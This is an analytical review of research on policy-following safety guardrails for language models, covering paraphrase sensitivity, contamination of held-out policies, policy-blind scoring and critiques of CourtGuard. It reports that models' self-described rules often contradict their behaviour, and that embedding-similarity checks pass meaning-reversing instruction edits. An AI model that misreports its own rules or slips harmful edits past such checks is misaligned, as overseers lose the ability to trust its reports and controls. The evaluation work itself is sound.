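Three annotators compared rewrites with the original on six dimensions: force (must, should or may), scope (which behaviour the rule covers), exceptions, burden of proof (who has to justify what), default rule (the verdict when the facts are unclear) and threshold (how bad something must be to count). The invented rules below show a paraphrase and a change in meaning for each dimension.

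| Dimension | Rule | Paraphrase | Real change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Force | Sellers must not list knives. | Knife listings are forbidden. | Sellers should avoid listing knives. |
| Scope | Do not post a stranger's home address. | Strangers' home addresses may not appear in posts. | Do not post a stranger's address. |
| Exceptions | Block nudity, except in medical images. | Medical images may show nudity. Block it elsewhere. | Block nudity, except in medical drawings. |
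| Burden of proof | Remove concert videos unless the uploader proves permission. | Concert videos stay up only if the uploader proves permission. | Remove concert videos if the artist proves a lack of permission. |
| Default rule | If a user's age is unclear, block the message. | Block messages from users of unclear age. | If a user's age is unclear, allow the message. |
| Threshold | Block stunts that risk any injury. | Stunts are not allowed if they could hurt someone at all. | Block stunts that risk serious injury. |

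Most of the edits that change the policy's meaning alter only a few words, but each can change a verdict. Deleting "home" extends the second rule to office addresses. Changing the burden of proof allows every concert video for which nobody has proved anything either way. A change in a rule's force is the least clear case, because a guardrail can only allow or block, and it isn't obvious which is right when a seller should have avoided something but didn't.

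Three annotators rated each of the six dimensions as preserved, weakened or broken, and a rewrite counted as equivalent only if all three rated every dimension as preserved. Of the rewrites meant to be equivalent, 97% passed at the first attempt, and Weng and colleagues regenerated the rest until they passed. They describe annotating 500 pairs, but three equivalent rewrites for each of 500 records would make 1,500, so it is unclear how the annotation covered every rewrite.

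The paper's own examples also suggest that the standard was looser than it sounds. Authorisation isn't the same as consent, since a court can authorise a hospital to share a patient's records without the patient agreeing. The weaker-force example softens "must not" but also replaces "verified" with "reasonable indication", which lowers the proof required. But the annotators also found that 30% of the rewrites designed to change the meaning preserved all six dimensions.

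### Subtracting the flips that would have happened anyway

Language models can give different answers to an identical prompt, even at the setting meant to make them most repeatable. Weng and colleagues therefore ran each model three times on the unchanged policy and measured how often two runs disagreed. The excess flip rate of a rewrite $T$ subtracts this baseline:

$$\Delta(T) = P_{\text{flip}}(T) - P_{\text{rerun}}$$

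After correcting for disagreement between reruns, Claude Haiku 4.5 was more sensitive to wording than GPT-5.4-mini, although its raw flip rate was lower. Moving an exception flipped about 9.5% of GPT-5.4-mini's verdicts and 7.1% of Claude's, while reruns disagreed 6.8% of the time for GPT-5.4-mini and 0.7% for Claude. The excess rates are therefore 2.7 percentage points for GPT-5.4-mini and 6.4 for Claude.

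The baseline may be slightly too high. Weng and colleagues appear to count a flip whenever a verdict differs from the majority of the three reruns, which varies less than a single run. Suppose a model gives its less common verdict 5% of the time on every record. Two single runs would disagree on 9.5% of records, but a single run would disagree with the majority of three on only 5.7%, so a rewrite with no effect would have an excess rate of about −4%. For models with noisy reruns, a real effect of up to about three points could therefore appear as an excess near zero.

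### What the rewrites did

The first five columns of figures give excess flip rates. The last column gives the share of all verdicts that flipped when a lenient policy replaced a strict one, without subtracting the share that flipped on reruns.

| Model | Syntax | Synonyms | Exception moved | Weaker force | Framing | Strict to lenient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 1.3% | −0.6% | 2.7% | 1.0% | 0.5% | 61.5% |
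| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.5% | 1.1% | 6.4% | 4.9% | 6.8% | 32.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 1.2% | 0.6% | 9.1% | −2.5% | 3.0% | 70.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10.4% | 5.8% | 6.6% | 6.1% | 9.7% | 35.0% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 0.0% | −1.5% | −0.8% | 1.2% | 0.6% | 59.0% |

Weng and colleagues report in their abstract that equivalent rewrites flip up to 9.1% of verdicts above the baseline. That is DeepSeek's figure for the moved exception. The results table has a higher figure, 10.4% for Gemini after a change of syntax, but the 9.1% is more dependable. Gemini gave unreadable answers to 153 of 735 equivalent rewrites, and the 10.4% leaves these out. When the researchers collected the data again, Gemini's syntax effect fell to about 1–2%, while DeepSeek's exception effect stayed at 9%.

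Of the three equivalent rewrites, moving an exception had the largest effect on three of the four smaller models, though the 2.7% effect on GPT-5.4-mini could be chance. In one record, an agent republishes a public-health article in a blog post, and both human labels are "safe". DeepSeek also answered "safe" in all three reruns and after the syntax rewrite. It answered "unsafe" after the synonym rewrite and after the exception was moved, with the explanation that the agent hadn't verified its authorisation to use the article.

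A model that is steady under rewrites of one policy may not be steady under rewrites of another. Weng and colleagues repeated the test with a second base policy, built from the benchmark's own risk categories. GPT-5.4-mini went from the least sensitive of the four smaller models (1.1% averaged over the equivalent rewrites) to the most sensitive (6.1%), while Claude went from 3.6% to 0.5%. Adding version numbers and audit notes to the policy also changed 43 of the four models' 800 verdicts, though these additions contain no rules. Of those changes, 35 were from "safe" to "unsafe".

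Switching from the strict policy to the lenient one is a much larger edit. The strict policy forbids sharing user data with anyone the user has not explicitly authorised. The lenient policy requires clear evidence that the user did not authorise the recipient, or that the disclosure does significant harm. In borderline cases, the model should lean towards "unsafe" under the strict policy and "safe" under the lenient one. The switch therefore changes the force, threshold, burden of proof and default rule together. Across all five models, it flipped 516 verdicts, 515 of them in the correct direction, from "unsafe" to "safe".

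GPT-5.6-sol, the only large model in the study, had no excess flips after equivalent rewrites. Weng and colleagues still rate it as "fragile", mainly because 31% of its flips came from equivalent rewrites on clear records, where the strict and lenient human labels agree. That share is poor evidence that the model is sensitive to wording alone. Three of the five rewrites are equivalent and two thirds of the labelled records are clear, so 40% of flips would fall in this group if they were scattered at random.

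### Can the models tell the two kinds of change apart?

The threshold switch flipped more than four times as many of Gemini's verdicts as the average equivalent rewrite did, even with rerun noise subtracted from both figures. The ratio is about nine for Claude, 19 for DeepSeek and 50 for GPT-5.4-mini. For this switch, the numbers don't support Weng and colleagues' conclusion that the models react to real changes and to mere rewording with "comparable strength" and can't distinguish them.

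The claim is better supported for small changes. Weakening the force of the rules flipped 4.9% of Claude's verdicts and reframing them flipped 6.8%, while merely moving an exception flipped 6.4%. For DeepSeek, moving an exception had three times the effect of reframing, and weakening the rules had no measurable effect. This doesn't prove that the models misread the small changes, because nobody worked out how many verdicts should have changed, and annotators judged that almost a third of these rewrites didn't change the meaning. But the study offers no evidence that the smaller models can distinguish a slight change of meaning from a change of style.

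A big response in the right direction doesn't prove careful reading either. The switch used 200 records, including 50 on which the benchmark's strict and lenient human labels differ. Claude flipped its verdict on 34% of those 50 and on 31% of the other 150, where the human labels agree. DeepSeek flipped on 78% and 68%. If the human labels matched these two policies, a perfect model would flip on all of the 50 and none of the 150, but the annotators followed the benchmark's own standards, so these rates aren't a fair measure of accuracy. Still, the pattern looks more like a general lean towards "safe" than a judgment of each case, and a guardrail can lean that way by responding only to a policy's lenient tone.

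A drop of several points on a held-out policy test may come from wording alone. Testers could easily check for this by running the test with several equivalent wordings of each policy and reporting the spread of scores.

### Why text similarity gets the order wrong

A computer can estimate a policy's novelty in seconds by comparing its text with the training policies. There are two standard methods for making this comparison.

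N-gram overlap counts the runs of $n$ consecutive words that two texts share. According to *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples* (Yang, Chiang and colleagues, 2023), GPT-3's developers looked for shared runs of 13 words, and GPT-4's developers looked for shared strings of 50 characters. Runs of three words suit a single clause better.

Embedding similarity turns each text into a list of numbers, called a vector, and measures the angle between two vectors:

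$$\cos(a,b) = \frac{a \cdot b}{\|a\|\,\|b\|}$$

A cosine of 1 means the vectors point the same way. In the simplest version, each number in a vector is the number of times a particular word occurs. Trained embedding models produce better vectors, in which synonyms lie close together, but the word-count version is easy to work out by hand.

The syntax rewrite of the clause about private information keeps its meaning, but replacing "must not" with "may" changes it by allowing the agent to share private information without verified authorisation.

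The original has ten words, so it has eight runs of three consecutive words. The syntax rewrite shares none of these runs because it reorders nearly everything, while the reversed clause shares four. The cosine uses the number of different words in each text, which is ten for the original, 14 for the syntax rewrite and nine for the reversed clause. Each edit shares eight words with the original, so the cosine is $8/\sqrt{10 \times 14} = 0.68$ for the syntax rewrite and $8/\sqrt{10 \times 9} = 0.84$ for the reversed clause.

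| Edit | Shared three-word runs | Word-count cosine | Verdicts that change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Syntax rewrite | 0 of 8 | 0.68 | None |
| "Must not" becomes "may" | 4 of 8 | 0.84 | Every unauthorised disclosure |

Both measures rank the reversed rule as more familiar than the paraphrase. A tester who picked held-out policies for their low similarity to the training set would choose the paraphrase and reject the reversed rule.

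Trained embeddings often have the same problem. Frias (2026), in *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, audited a safety check in an AI agent system that compares a rewritten instruction with the original and raises an alarm if the cosine similarity of their embeddings falls below 0.60. The check raised no alarm for any of 56 edits that changed the meaning, including one that changed "withhold the study drug" to "administer the study drug" and scored 0.96. The harmful edits scored between 0.83 and 1.00 and the faithful rewrites between 0.87 and 0.99, so no threshold would have separated them well. Edits that weakened "must" to "should" were among the hardest to catch. In one of the two test sets, every weakened instruction scored as more similar to its original than any faithful rewrite.

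The cause is largely how people write. In Frias's data, reversed instructions shared about 72% of their words with the original, and full paraphrases about 6%. When Frias compared reversals and paraphrases with equal word overlap, the two best embedding models ranked the paraphrase as closer 79% to 90% of the time. These embeddings therefore carry information about meaning, but differences in wording usually outweigh it. The audit is small, with only 15 faithful rewrites. *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) shows the same effect in a single example, a long sentence about grants. Adding two harmless words gave a cosine of 0.96, and negating one of the two versions raised it to 0.98.

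Legal text is closer to policy text, and Baral (2026), in *LexFlip*, tested similarity measures on 373 small edits to Quebec statutes. A typical edit replaces *doit* (must) with *peut* (may). Baral compared the drop in similarity after an edit with the full drop from identical sentences to unrelated ones. LaBSE, an embedding model, gives identical sentences 1.00, edited ones 0.97 and unrelated ones 0.29, so the edit accounts for about 4% of the full drop. The six other embedding measures were no more sensitive to the edits.

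Scores from entailment models, which predict whether one sentence follows from another, moved by 67% of their range when Baral ran the models in both directions. These models seem promising as a replacement but are unproven. Baral didn't test them on harmless paraphrases, so they may react to any edit of this form, and an entailment model that Frias tried did little better than chance on instructions from a separate writing session. Some changes are also hard to detect with nearly any measure. For example, swapping the insurer and the insured, which changes who bears a duty, moved Baral's 13 measures by an average of only 3.5% of their range.

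### Rephrased test items that slip past filters

The other half of this problem is familiar content in new words, which developers encountered when they tried to keep test questions out of training data. Yang and colleagues rephrased questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, and trained Llama-2-13B on the rephrased versions. Its score on the original questions rose from 54.8 to 85.9. In the three subjects they checked, a search for ten-word sequences shared with the original questions detected none of the rephrased ones.

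Embedding search did better but needed a different threshold for each subject, because a threshold high enough to keep unrelated algebra questions apart misses many rephrased sociology questions. So Yang and colleagues used embeddings only to shortlist candidates, and asked GPT-4 whether each pair was the same question. This gave F1 scores of 0.94 to 0.97 on English rephrasings. But the non-matching pairs in that test were random, so the scores don't show that GPT-4 would detect a single reversed clause. They also didn't settle how to treat two maths problems that differ only in their numbers. The same issue arises with policies that differ by one clause, like several in Song and colleagues' benchmark.

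In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) searched the published training data of the language model Olmo 3 for "semantic duplicates" of test problems. They count a training item as a duplicate if learning to solve it is enough to solve the test item. They found at least one duplicate for every problem in a test of short Python programs and for 76% of the problems in a harder programming test. No standard filter removed more than 6.5% of the duplicates.

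Training on duplicates of some benchmark items can also raise scores on the other items. Spiesberger and colleagues trained three models on ordinary data that included a few duplicates of half the items in MuSR, a reasoning benchmark. They used four duplicates per item in 10,000 examples, which they estimated to be the natural rate. Accuracy on the other half of the benchmark was 10 to 11 points higher than without the duplicates. In a separate experiment, training on items that merely had similar embeddings produced no such gain. Duplicates of a set of logic puzzles barely helped, and one version of them lowered accuracy.

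These tests cover reasoning and programming, so the effect may differ in size for guardrails, but the definition still applies well. A training rule duplicates a held-out rule if a guardrail that has learned the first would give the right verdicts under the second, whatever the wording, so their decision disagreement is zero. The result for the other half of the benchmark also raises a concern about policy banks such as DynaGuard's, where the same process produces the training and test rules. Even if a held-out rule has no duplicate in training, a guardrail might do better on it after training on duplicates of its neighbours.

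*Beyond Surface-Level Similarity* (2025) sorts leaks into four kinds: exact questions, paraphrases, questions on similar topics, and questions that need similar reasoning. DynaGuard's split between training and test rules excludes only the first kind.

### A checklist for held-out policies

The six dimensions could also describe how a held-out rule differs from what a guardrail was trained on. This is a new suggestion. Weng and colleagues use the dimensions only to certify rewrites, and nobody has tested them for this purpose. It would work in three steps:

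1. For each held-out rule, find the training rule whose verdicts come closest. Text similarity can supply candidates, but a person or a strong model has to read them.
2. Mark each of the six dimensions as the same or changed, and note whether the change makes the rule stricter or more lenient.
3. Count the test items whose correct verdict changes as a result, and report the score on those items separately.

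A held-out rule with no changed dimension is only a paraphrase. Applied to some rules from earlier sections, the second step gives:

| Held-out rule | Nearest familiar rule | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| No nudity, except in medical or educational contexts | No nudity | Exceptions (more lenient) |
| No financial advice, for a regulated firm | MLCommons specialised advice | Exceptions (a disclaimer no longer helps) and scope (covers questions too) |
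| Financial-services defamation | MLCommons defamation | Scope (adds organisations) and burden of proof (unverified claims count) |
| Bank identity check | No identity documents in images | Scope (reversed) |
| No wallhacks or smurf accounts | None | No counterpart |

The last row needs its own label because the dimensions describe changes to an existing rule and don't cover new subjects.

The third step is necessary because the number of verdicts a change affects depends on the test items, as it did for the nudity policies.

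Annotators would probably also disagree more than the 97% pass rate suggests, since that figure comes from rewrites designed to be equivalent. In a dataset Baral describes, five law students rated how well a language model's simplified versions of 297 insurance clauses kept their legal meaning. On a ten-point scale, the highest and lowest ratings were at least six points apart for 63% of the clauses. Anyone who uses the checklist should therefore publish the separate ratings for each dimension, so readers can see which changes the annotators disputed.

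## What a model scores when the policy is taken away

The checklist requires the text of the policies a model has already learned, which testers often don't have. They can instead delete the held-out policy from the prompt and run the test again. The model's score without the policy is called its policy-blind score. A high policy-blind score means the model had already learned the rules or could infer them.

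### Three runs of one test

The full test runs the model on the same items three times. The tester gives the model the tested policy in the first run, no policy in the second, and a different policy in the third, then scores all three runs against the tested policy. The first score minus the second is the gain from the policy text.

A small gain can mean that the model already knew the policy or couldn't apply it. The table below gives invented scores for 100 messages, half of which the tested policy forbids. The policy in the third run requires the opposite verdict on 40 of them.

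| | Tested policy | No policy | Different policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar policy, model follows the text | 90 | 88 | 58 |
| Familiar policy, model ignores the text | 88 | 88 | 88 |
| New policy, model applies it | 90 | 55 | 58 |
| New policy, model fails to apply it | 57 | 55 | 55 |

The two scores of 58 are for a model assumed to apply the different policy with 90% accuracy. Of the 60 messages on which the policies agree, it gets 54 right. It also gets 4 of the other 40 right because it misapplies the different policy to them.

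In the first and last rows, the policy text adds only two points, but for different reasons. The model that scores 88 without the policy had little left to learn from it, while the model that scores 55 had much to learn but did not learn the rules from the text. The models in the first two rows both know the policy, and only the third run shows that the first, unlike the second, would follow a different policy if an operator supplied one.

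The policy-blind score also has to beat the best constant answer, such as allowing everything, which scores 50 here. Flip pairs like those of Song and colleagues are designed so that a model can't score well without seeing the policy.

### Customer-service agents without their rules

The clearest example of policy removal comes from *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), which tests AI agents on customer service requests for an online shop (115 tasks) and an airline (50 tasks). A language model plays the customer. The agent has the company's policy in its system prompt, talks to the customer and uses software tools to change orders or bookings. It solves a task only if the database ends up in the one correct state and the customer has received the information they asked for.

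Yao and colleagues then removed the policy from the prompt. These are the percentages of tasks solved:

| Model | Domain | With policy | Without policy | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Retail | 61.2 | 56.8 | 4.4 |
| GPT-4o | Airline | 33.2 | 10.8 | 22.4 |
| GPT-3.5 | Retail | 20.0 | 14.5 | 5.5 |
| GPT-3.5 | Airline | 10.8 | 9.6 | 1.2 |

(Their main results give GPT-4o's airline score with the policy as 35.2, which would make the loss 24.4.)

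Yao and colleagues link the difference between the domains to how closely the rules follow common sense. The retail rules are simple, and the researchers suggest that the agents mostly succeeded by using the tools intuitively. The airline's rules are more arbitrary. For example, the baggage allowance depends on the passenger's membership tier and cabin, and a passenger who can't change a basic economy flight may still be able to cancel and rebook.

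Removing the policy lowered GPT-3.5's score on the airline tasks, where the rules were hardest to guess, by less than any other drop in the table. This result matches the last row of the invented example, because GPT-3.5 did badly with or without the policy. Yao and colleagues conclude that it couldn't process the airline's complex rules. GPT-4o without the policy solved as many airline tasks as GPT-3.5 did with it.

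Common sense may be only part of the reason the retail loss is small. The retail tools also enforce some rules. The tool for exchanging items checks whether the order has been delivered, so an agent can encounter that rule without having read it. The airline's booking tool, by contrast, leaves the agent to apply the baggage allowance. Many retail tasks are also hard for reasons unrelated to the policy. When Yao and colleagues examined 36 of GPT-4o's retail failures, they attributed about a quarter to misunderstanding the domain or its rules. More than half involved a wrong detail, such as exchanging a lamp for the wrong model.

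These aren't safety policies, and both models are long out of date. No one seems to have repeated the experiment on τ-bench with current models. The closest newer result is in *Governance by Construction for Generalist Agents* (2026), where an agent built on GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, solved 46% of 26 tasks with no policies, 72% with two and 78% with five. But the paper uses "policy" broadly, to cover both rules about which questions the agent should decline and a warning about tools that often return errors. No model could guess which tools those are, so a gain from such a warning doesn't show that a model can follow unfamiliar norms.

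### Safety tests with the policy removed

Few guardrail studies report a policy-blind score, and the ones that do reach very different results.

When Li and colleagues removed the whole policy from the prompts of three models, accuracy fell by 12 to 20 points. F1 fell to below 6 for all three, from 27 for Qwen3-4B, 55 for its "thinking" version and 57 for DynaGuard-8B. The rules were clearly hard to guess. Without them, the models answered "safe" almost every time, so their remaining accuracy mostly reflected the share of safe items in the test.

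By this measure, DynaGuard depends on the policy text more than the other two models. But when Li and colleagues deleted only the violated rules, in the test described in the first section, DynaGuard changed its verdict to "safe" far less often than Qwen3-4B. The thinking version did so most often, in 82% of cases. So DynaGuard seems to need some list of rules before it flags anything, but often still flags a message after the relevant rule is removed. A guardrail that has always seen a policy in training may treat an empty prompt as a signal to answer "safe". Testers could check for this by adding a run with irrelevant rules of about the same length.

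In *BabelSafe*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026) found much smaller effects. They extracted safety rules from 17 regulatory sources in 13 jurisdictions, wrote test items in the original languages, and trained a guardrail on part of the data. These are its F1 scores:

| Test items | Without policy | With policy | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple user requests | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.02 |
| Requests disguised as professional inquiries | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.02 |
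| Chatbot responses | 0.54 | 0.66 | 0.12 |

Zhao and colleagues attribute the small gains to general safety knowledge that the model has already internalised. That may be true, but they also trained it on requests written from the same rules. The policy text helped most on chatbot responses, which they kept out of the training data entirely. They also made these responses deliberately borderline, so the larger gain could come from the model not having trained on responses, from harder cases that require the policy's exact wording, or from both.

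Another way to remove the policy is to train a second guardrail without one. *RePolicy* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) came close to this. It describes a guardrail for AI agents that picks relevant policies from a library before it judges what an agent did. This guardrail's average F1 over six benchmarks was 88.2. A version trained without the picking step, which apparently judges without the policies' text, scored 85.8, and the untrained base model scored 58.5. About 27 of the 30 points gained in training therefore didn't depend on picking a policy.

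The guardrail may still use its policies despite this result. The six benchmarks came with their own labels, and Jiang and colleagues wrote the policies separately, so a policy can improve the score only where it agrees with a benchmark's definition of unsafe behaviour. A model can also learn that definition from ordinary training examples.

### How often a frozen classifier already complies

When a company installs an existing safety classifier without retraining it, the classifier's score is policy-blind. The classifier doesn't see the company's policy, so its verdicts match that policy only as far as its training happened to agree with it. *Regime-Conditional Verification* (Sandoval and Topcu, 2026) calls this match "adherence" and measures it for three classifiers on two public datasets. A language model, GPT-5-Nano, supplied the correct verdicts by applying the company's written policy.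 The last row gives the agreement between those verdicts and the datasets' own human labels.

| | PKU-SafeRLHF | WildGuardMix |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-Guard-3 | 86.4% | 92.3% |
| WildGuard | 90.6% | 93.2% |
| Beaver | 78.7% | 89.8% |
| Human labels | 92.0% | 93.0% |

Without seeing the policy, the classifiers agreed with it on 79% to 93% of items. Agreement was this high because the policy's decisions differ from the ordinary human safety labels on only 7% or 8% of items, and some of those differences must be GPT-5-Nano's mistakes. On WildGuardMix, the source of its training data, WildGuard matches the policy about as well as the human labels do. A score of 93% on this "custom policy" would therefore be almost no evidence that a model had adapted to it.

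Sandoval and Topcu also looked at one clause separately, which is more informative. The clause counts a chatbot's agreement to help with a harmful request as a violation, even if the reply contains nothing harmful yet. WildGuard's training covered this kind of violation, and it caught 91% of such cases in PKU-SafeRLHF. The clause was new to Llama-Guard-3 and Beaver, which had been trained only on violations involving harmful content. On the same dataset, their detection rates were about 12 points lower under the new clause than under the clauses they had trained on. They still caught many violations, presumably because a chatbot that agrees to help with something harmful often also says something harmful.

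### Swapping the policy

Swapping the policy can show whether a model follows the text even when its policy-blind score is high. In *GMP*, Dong, She and colleagues (2026) had models judge the same 2,000 posts under four sets of rules, for news livestream comments, esports chat, shopping reviews and a programming forum. Each set lists what it forbids and allows everything else. An ordinary insult that targets no particular group breaks the shopping rules but is allowed in esports chat, where only insults about gender are forbidden. A model that applied its own fixed standard instead of the rules would give the same verdict in both settings, so one of its verdicts would be wrong.

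Dong and colleagues tested more than 20 models and found that they struggled to update their verdicts, especially when the rules allowed something that general safety norms discourage. They say the models fall back on memorised patterns. A panel of language models produced a separate set of labels for each context, and those models may have the same tendencies as the ones being tested. If so, the labels would miss some of the failures.

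Company rules raise the opposite problem, because they often forbid things that a model would normally do. In *COMPASS*, Choi, Lee and colleagues (2026) wrote policies for the chatbots of eight simulated organisations and put these policies in the system prompts. For example, the car company's chatbot must not mention other manufacturers. Seven models, all from 2024 or 2025, correctly answered at least 97% of plain requests that the policies allowed, but correctly refused only 13% to 40% of plain requests that the policies prohibited.

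Most chatbots would probably discuss rival car makers unless told not to, so a run without the policies would also give high scores on allowed requests and low scores on prohibited ones. The low scores on prohibited requests show that the models were failing to apply a new policy, even though adding the policy text would change their scores little, as it does for a familiar policy.

The rules were clear enough. When Choi and colleagues had a small model screen requests to the chatbots by the same rules, the system handled about 97% of the plain prohibited requests correctly. But the screen was far too strict, so the chatbots correctly answered only about 37% of the harder allowed requests. The marking may also explain part of the chatbots' low score, because it required an explicit refusal. A chatbot that changed the subject without breaking a rule would still lose the point.

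### Asking a model for its own rules

Removing the policy gives a score but doesn't identify the rules the model falls back on. One way to get these in writing is to ask. In *Do LLMs Follow Their Own Rules?*, Mittal (2026) put five questions to four general models about each of 45 categories of harm:

1. What does the model do by default?
2. When does it refuse?
3. When does it comply?
4. Does a fictional or professional setting change the answer?
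5. What is its policy in one sentence?

Another model sorted the answers into absolute rules (always refuse), conditional rules (refuse unless certain conditions hold), adaptive rules (the framing of the request matters too) and answers too vague to test.

A tester could use a model's description of its own rules as the nearest familiar policy to a held-out one. Suppose the described rule is to refuse all requests for medical dosages, but the held-out policy allows them for nurses. The tester can apply both rules to the test items and count those on which the decisions differ. This measures decision disagreement without access to the training data. The comparison also shows which items to examine, which a single policy-blind score can't do.

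But models' descriptions of their own behaviour are unreliable. Mittal checked the stated rules against 47,496 observations of what the models did. On a scale from 0 to 1, consistency was 0.25 for Llama-3.3-70B, 0.29 for DeepSeek-V3.1, 0.55 for GPT-4.1 and 0.80 for o4-mini, a reasoning model from OpenAI. DeepSeek's stated rule against religious proselytising was absolute, but it complied with the requests in that category. o4-mini was the most consistent model but gave the fewest testable rules, with none for 13 of the 45 categories.

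Some of the inconsistency may come from failing to recognise a harmful request, rather than from misreporting a rule. A person can sincerely hold a rule against helping burglars and still fail to recognise a burglar. The main test had 450 plain requests and 9,000 reworded versions. Llama refused 56% of the plain requests but only 19% of the reworded ones. Even so, 56% is low for a model whose stated rule was absolute refusal in 36 of the 45 categories.

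The four models' stated rules were of the same type in only five categories, so one model's stated rules are a poor guide to another's. Many guardrails can't be interviewed this way because their developers trained them to output little more than "safe" or "unsafe", so a tester has to infer their default rules from policy-blind verdicts. Stated rules work best as hypotheses about what a model will do, which the policy-blind run can check.

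### Measuring the gain in bits

Accuracy measures only whether a verdict is right, so it doesn't change when a policy raises a model's confidence from 55% to 95% in a verdict it would have given anyway. Conditional usable information takes confidence into account. *Conditional probing* (Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2021) introduced the measure for research on what language models represent internally. It measures how much one source of information adds to another for a given family of models.

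For a safety policy, let $X$ be the message, $P$ the policy text, $Y$ the correct verdict and $V$ the family of models. The gain from the policy text is

$$I_V(P \to Y \mid X) = H_V(Y \mid X) - H_V(Y \mid X, P)$$

Each $H_V$ is the uncertainty about the verdict that remains for the best model in the family:

$$H_V(Y \mid R) = \inf_{f \in V} \mathbb{E}\,[-\log_2 f[R](Y)]$$

Here $R$ is whatever the model sees, and $f[R](Y)$ is the probability it gives to the correct verdict. A model's uncertainty is 1 bit if it always gives the correct verdict a probability of 0.5, and 0 bits if that probability is always 1.

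Unlike ordinary mutual information, this measure depends on $V$. Hewitt and colleagues illustrate the difference with an encrypted document, which carries as much information about its topic as the plain version, although most readers can't use that information. Likewise, GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 were given the same airline policy in τ-bench, but only GPT-4o got much use out of it.

Applied to three rows of the invented example, with the simplifying assumption that the probability a model gives to the correct verdict always equals its accuracy, the formula gives:

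| | Uncertainty without policy | Uncertainty with policy | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar policy, model follows the text | 0.18 bits | 0.15 bits | 0.03 bits |
| New policy, model applies it | 0.86 bits | 0.15 bits | 0.71 bits |
| New policy, model fails to apply it | 0.86 bits | 0.81 bits | 0.05 bits |

The gain is again tiny in the first and last rows, so changing the unit doesn't remove the ambiguity. A study that uses this measure should report both uncertainties, because the first shows how much the model could have learned from the policy and the second shows how much the model still hadn't learned.

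*Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information* (2021) recommends bits because they allow comparisons across models and datasets. The measure also has a single-item version, which *Data Checklist* (2024) uses with the conditional version to test datasets. For a guardrail, the single-item version would compare the probability of the correct verdict on one message with and without the policy. This would identify the messages on which the policy matters. *Measuring Pointwise V-Usable Information In-Context-ly* (2023) estimates the single-item version through prompts, which is closer to how operators use guardrails.

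The formula compares the best model given the policy with the best model not given it, so applying it strictly means training both. If the test contains only one policy, the model trained without the policy text can learn the rules from the labels, and the gain is zero however strange the policy is. The training data therefore has to include similar messages under several policies. Deleting the policy from the prompt of an already trained guardrail avoids this problem, but it only approximates the formula, and the gain can be negative if the policy text makes the guardrail's predictions worse.

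### Guessable rules and trained rules

A high policy-blind score doesn't prove that a model was trained on the policy, because the model could also have inferred the rules from common sense or picked up clues in the test items, such as a hostile tone. But training on a policy can produce a high score. *Analyzing and Internalizing Complex Policy Documents for LLM Agents* (2025) describes training Qwen3-32B on policy documents so that its prompt no longer had to include them in full. On a simplified version of τ-bench, this shortened the input by 35%, and the model did slightly better than with the policy in its prompt.

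Testing the model from before guardrail training, without the policy, helps separate the explanations. If this base model scores 85 and the guardrail 88, guardrail training added little, and the rules were mostly guessable or already known from earlier training. If the base scores 55 and the guardrail 88, guardrail training probably taught the model the rules or similar ones. Dates can also help, because a model can't have read a policy written after its training data ended. A high policy-blind score on such a policy has to come from guessing or from similar older rules.

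A tester who only wants to know whether a guardrail adapts to the policy doesn't need to know whether it guessed a rule or memorised it. Either way, its score rises without help from the policy text, so the tester should discount both cases. The distinction matters more for judging whether a developer kept the policy out of training, and a policy-blind score alone isn't enough to show that they didn't.

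A low policy-blind score doesn't prove that the rules are new to a model either. The guardrail may answer "safe" by default when its prompt has no policy, as Li and colleagues' models did. It may also contain relevant knowledge that its verdicts don't reflect. Sandoval and Topcu trained a simple statistical model to identify Beaver's likely mistakes from its internal activations. On PKU-SafeRLHF, this model caught 81% of the unsafe items that Beaver had let through, without changing Beaver.

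A policy-blind score also applies only to the model tested, so benchmark developers can't certify a policy as new for every model. They can include a run without the policy in the test, so that anyone who reports a new guardrail's score can also report its policy-blind score.

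## Two claims of adaptation to new policies

In *CourtGuard*, Suleymanov, Bayramov and colleagues (2026) report 90% accuracy at detecting Wikipedia vandalism after swapping their guardrail's reference policy. OpenAI reports that gpt-oss-safeguard is much better than its base model at labelling content under several policies at once. Neither group did a policy-blind run, meaning the same test without the policy, so readers have to judge from other evidence how much the policy text contributed.

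### How CourtGuard judges an edit

CourtGuard is a set of prompts that makes a general model stage a small trial. It needs no fine-tuning. For Wikipedia edits, the trial has four steps:

1. The model writes a neutral summary of the edit, for example that the editor updated a date.
2. A search program finds the ten passages of the policy closest in meaning to the summary.
3. One copy of the model, the "attacker", argues that the edit is vandalism. A second copy, the "defender", looks for a good-faith explanation.
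4. A third copy, the "judge", reads the edit, the passages and both arguments, and gives a verdict. Its prompt tells it to call an edit vandalism only if it is at least 90% confident.

For ordinary safety tests, the program searches a five-page digest of the MLCommons hazard standard and OpenAI's usage policies. For this test, Suleymanov and colleagues replaced these with Wikipedia's vandalism policy, and say the system adapted "solely by swapping the reference policy".

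Their appendix shows a bigger change, because they also wrote new prompts for all three roles. The judge's new prompt lists what counts as vandalism, including gibberish, personal opinions and made-up facts, and instructs the model to use common sense first and check the policies when unsure. A company enforcing a different policy would have to write such prompts again. Some examples in the prompts are oddly specific, such as "awfully cute" and "kjfkd by tthmeans", and may come from real edits. If they came from the test edits, the prompts contained a few of the answers.

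### One hundred edits, all judged with the policy

The test edits come from the *PAN Wikipedia Vandalism Corpus 2010* (2010), a public collection of 32,452 edits. At least three crowdworkers reviewed each edit, and they identified 2,391 as vandalism. Suleymanov and colleagues sampled 50 vandalism edits and 50 regular ones. They compared CourtGuard with two models that simply read the core of the policy in a prompt:

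| System | Policy text it received | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | Core of the policy | 86% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | Core of the policy | 90% |
| CourtGuard, running on gpt-oss-20b | Ten retrieved passages | 90% |

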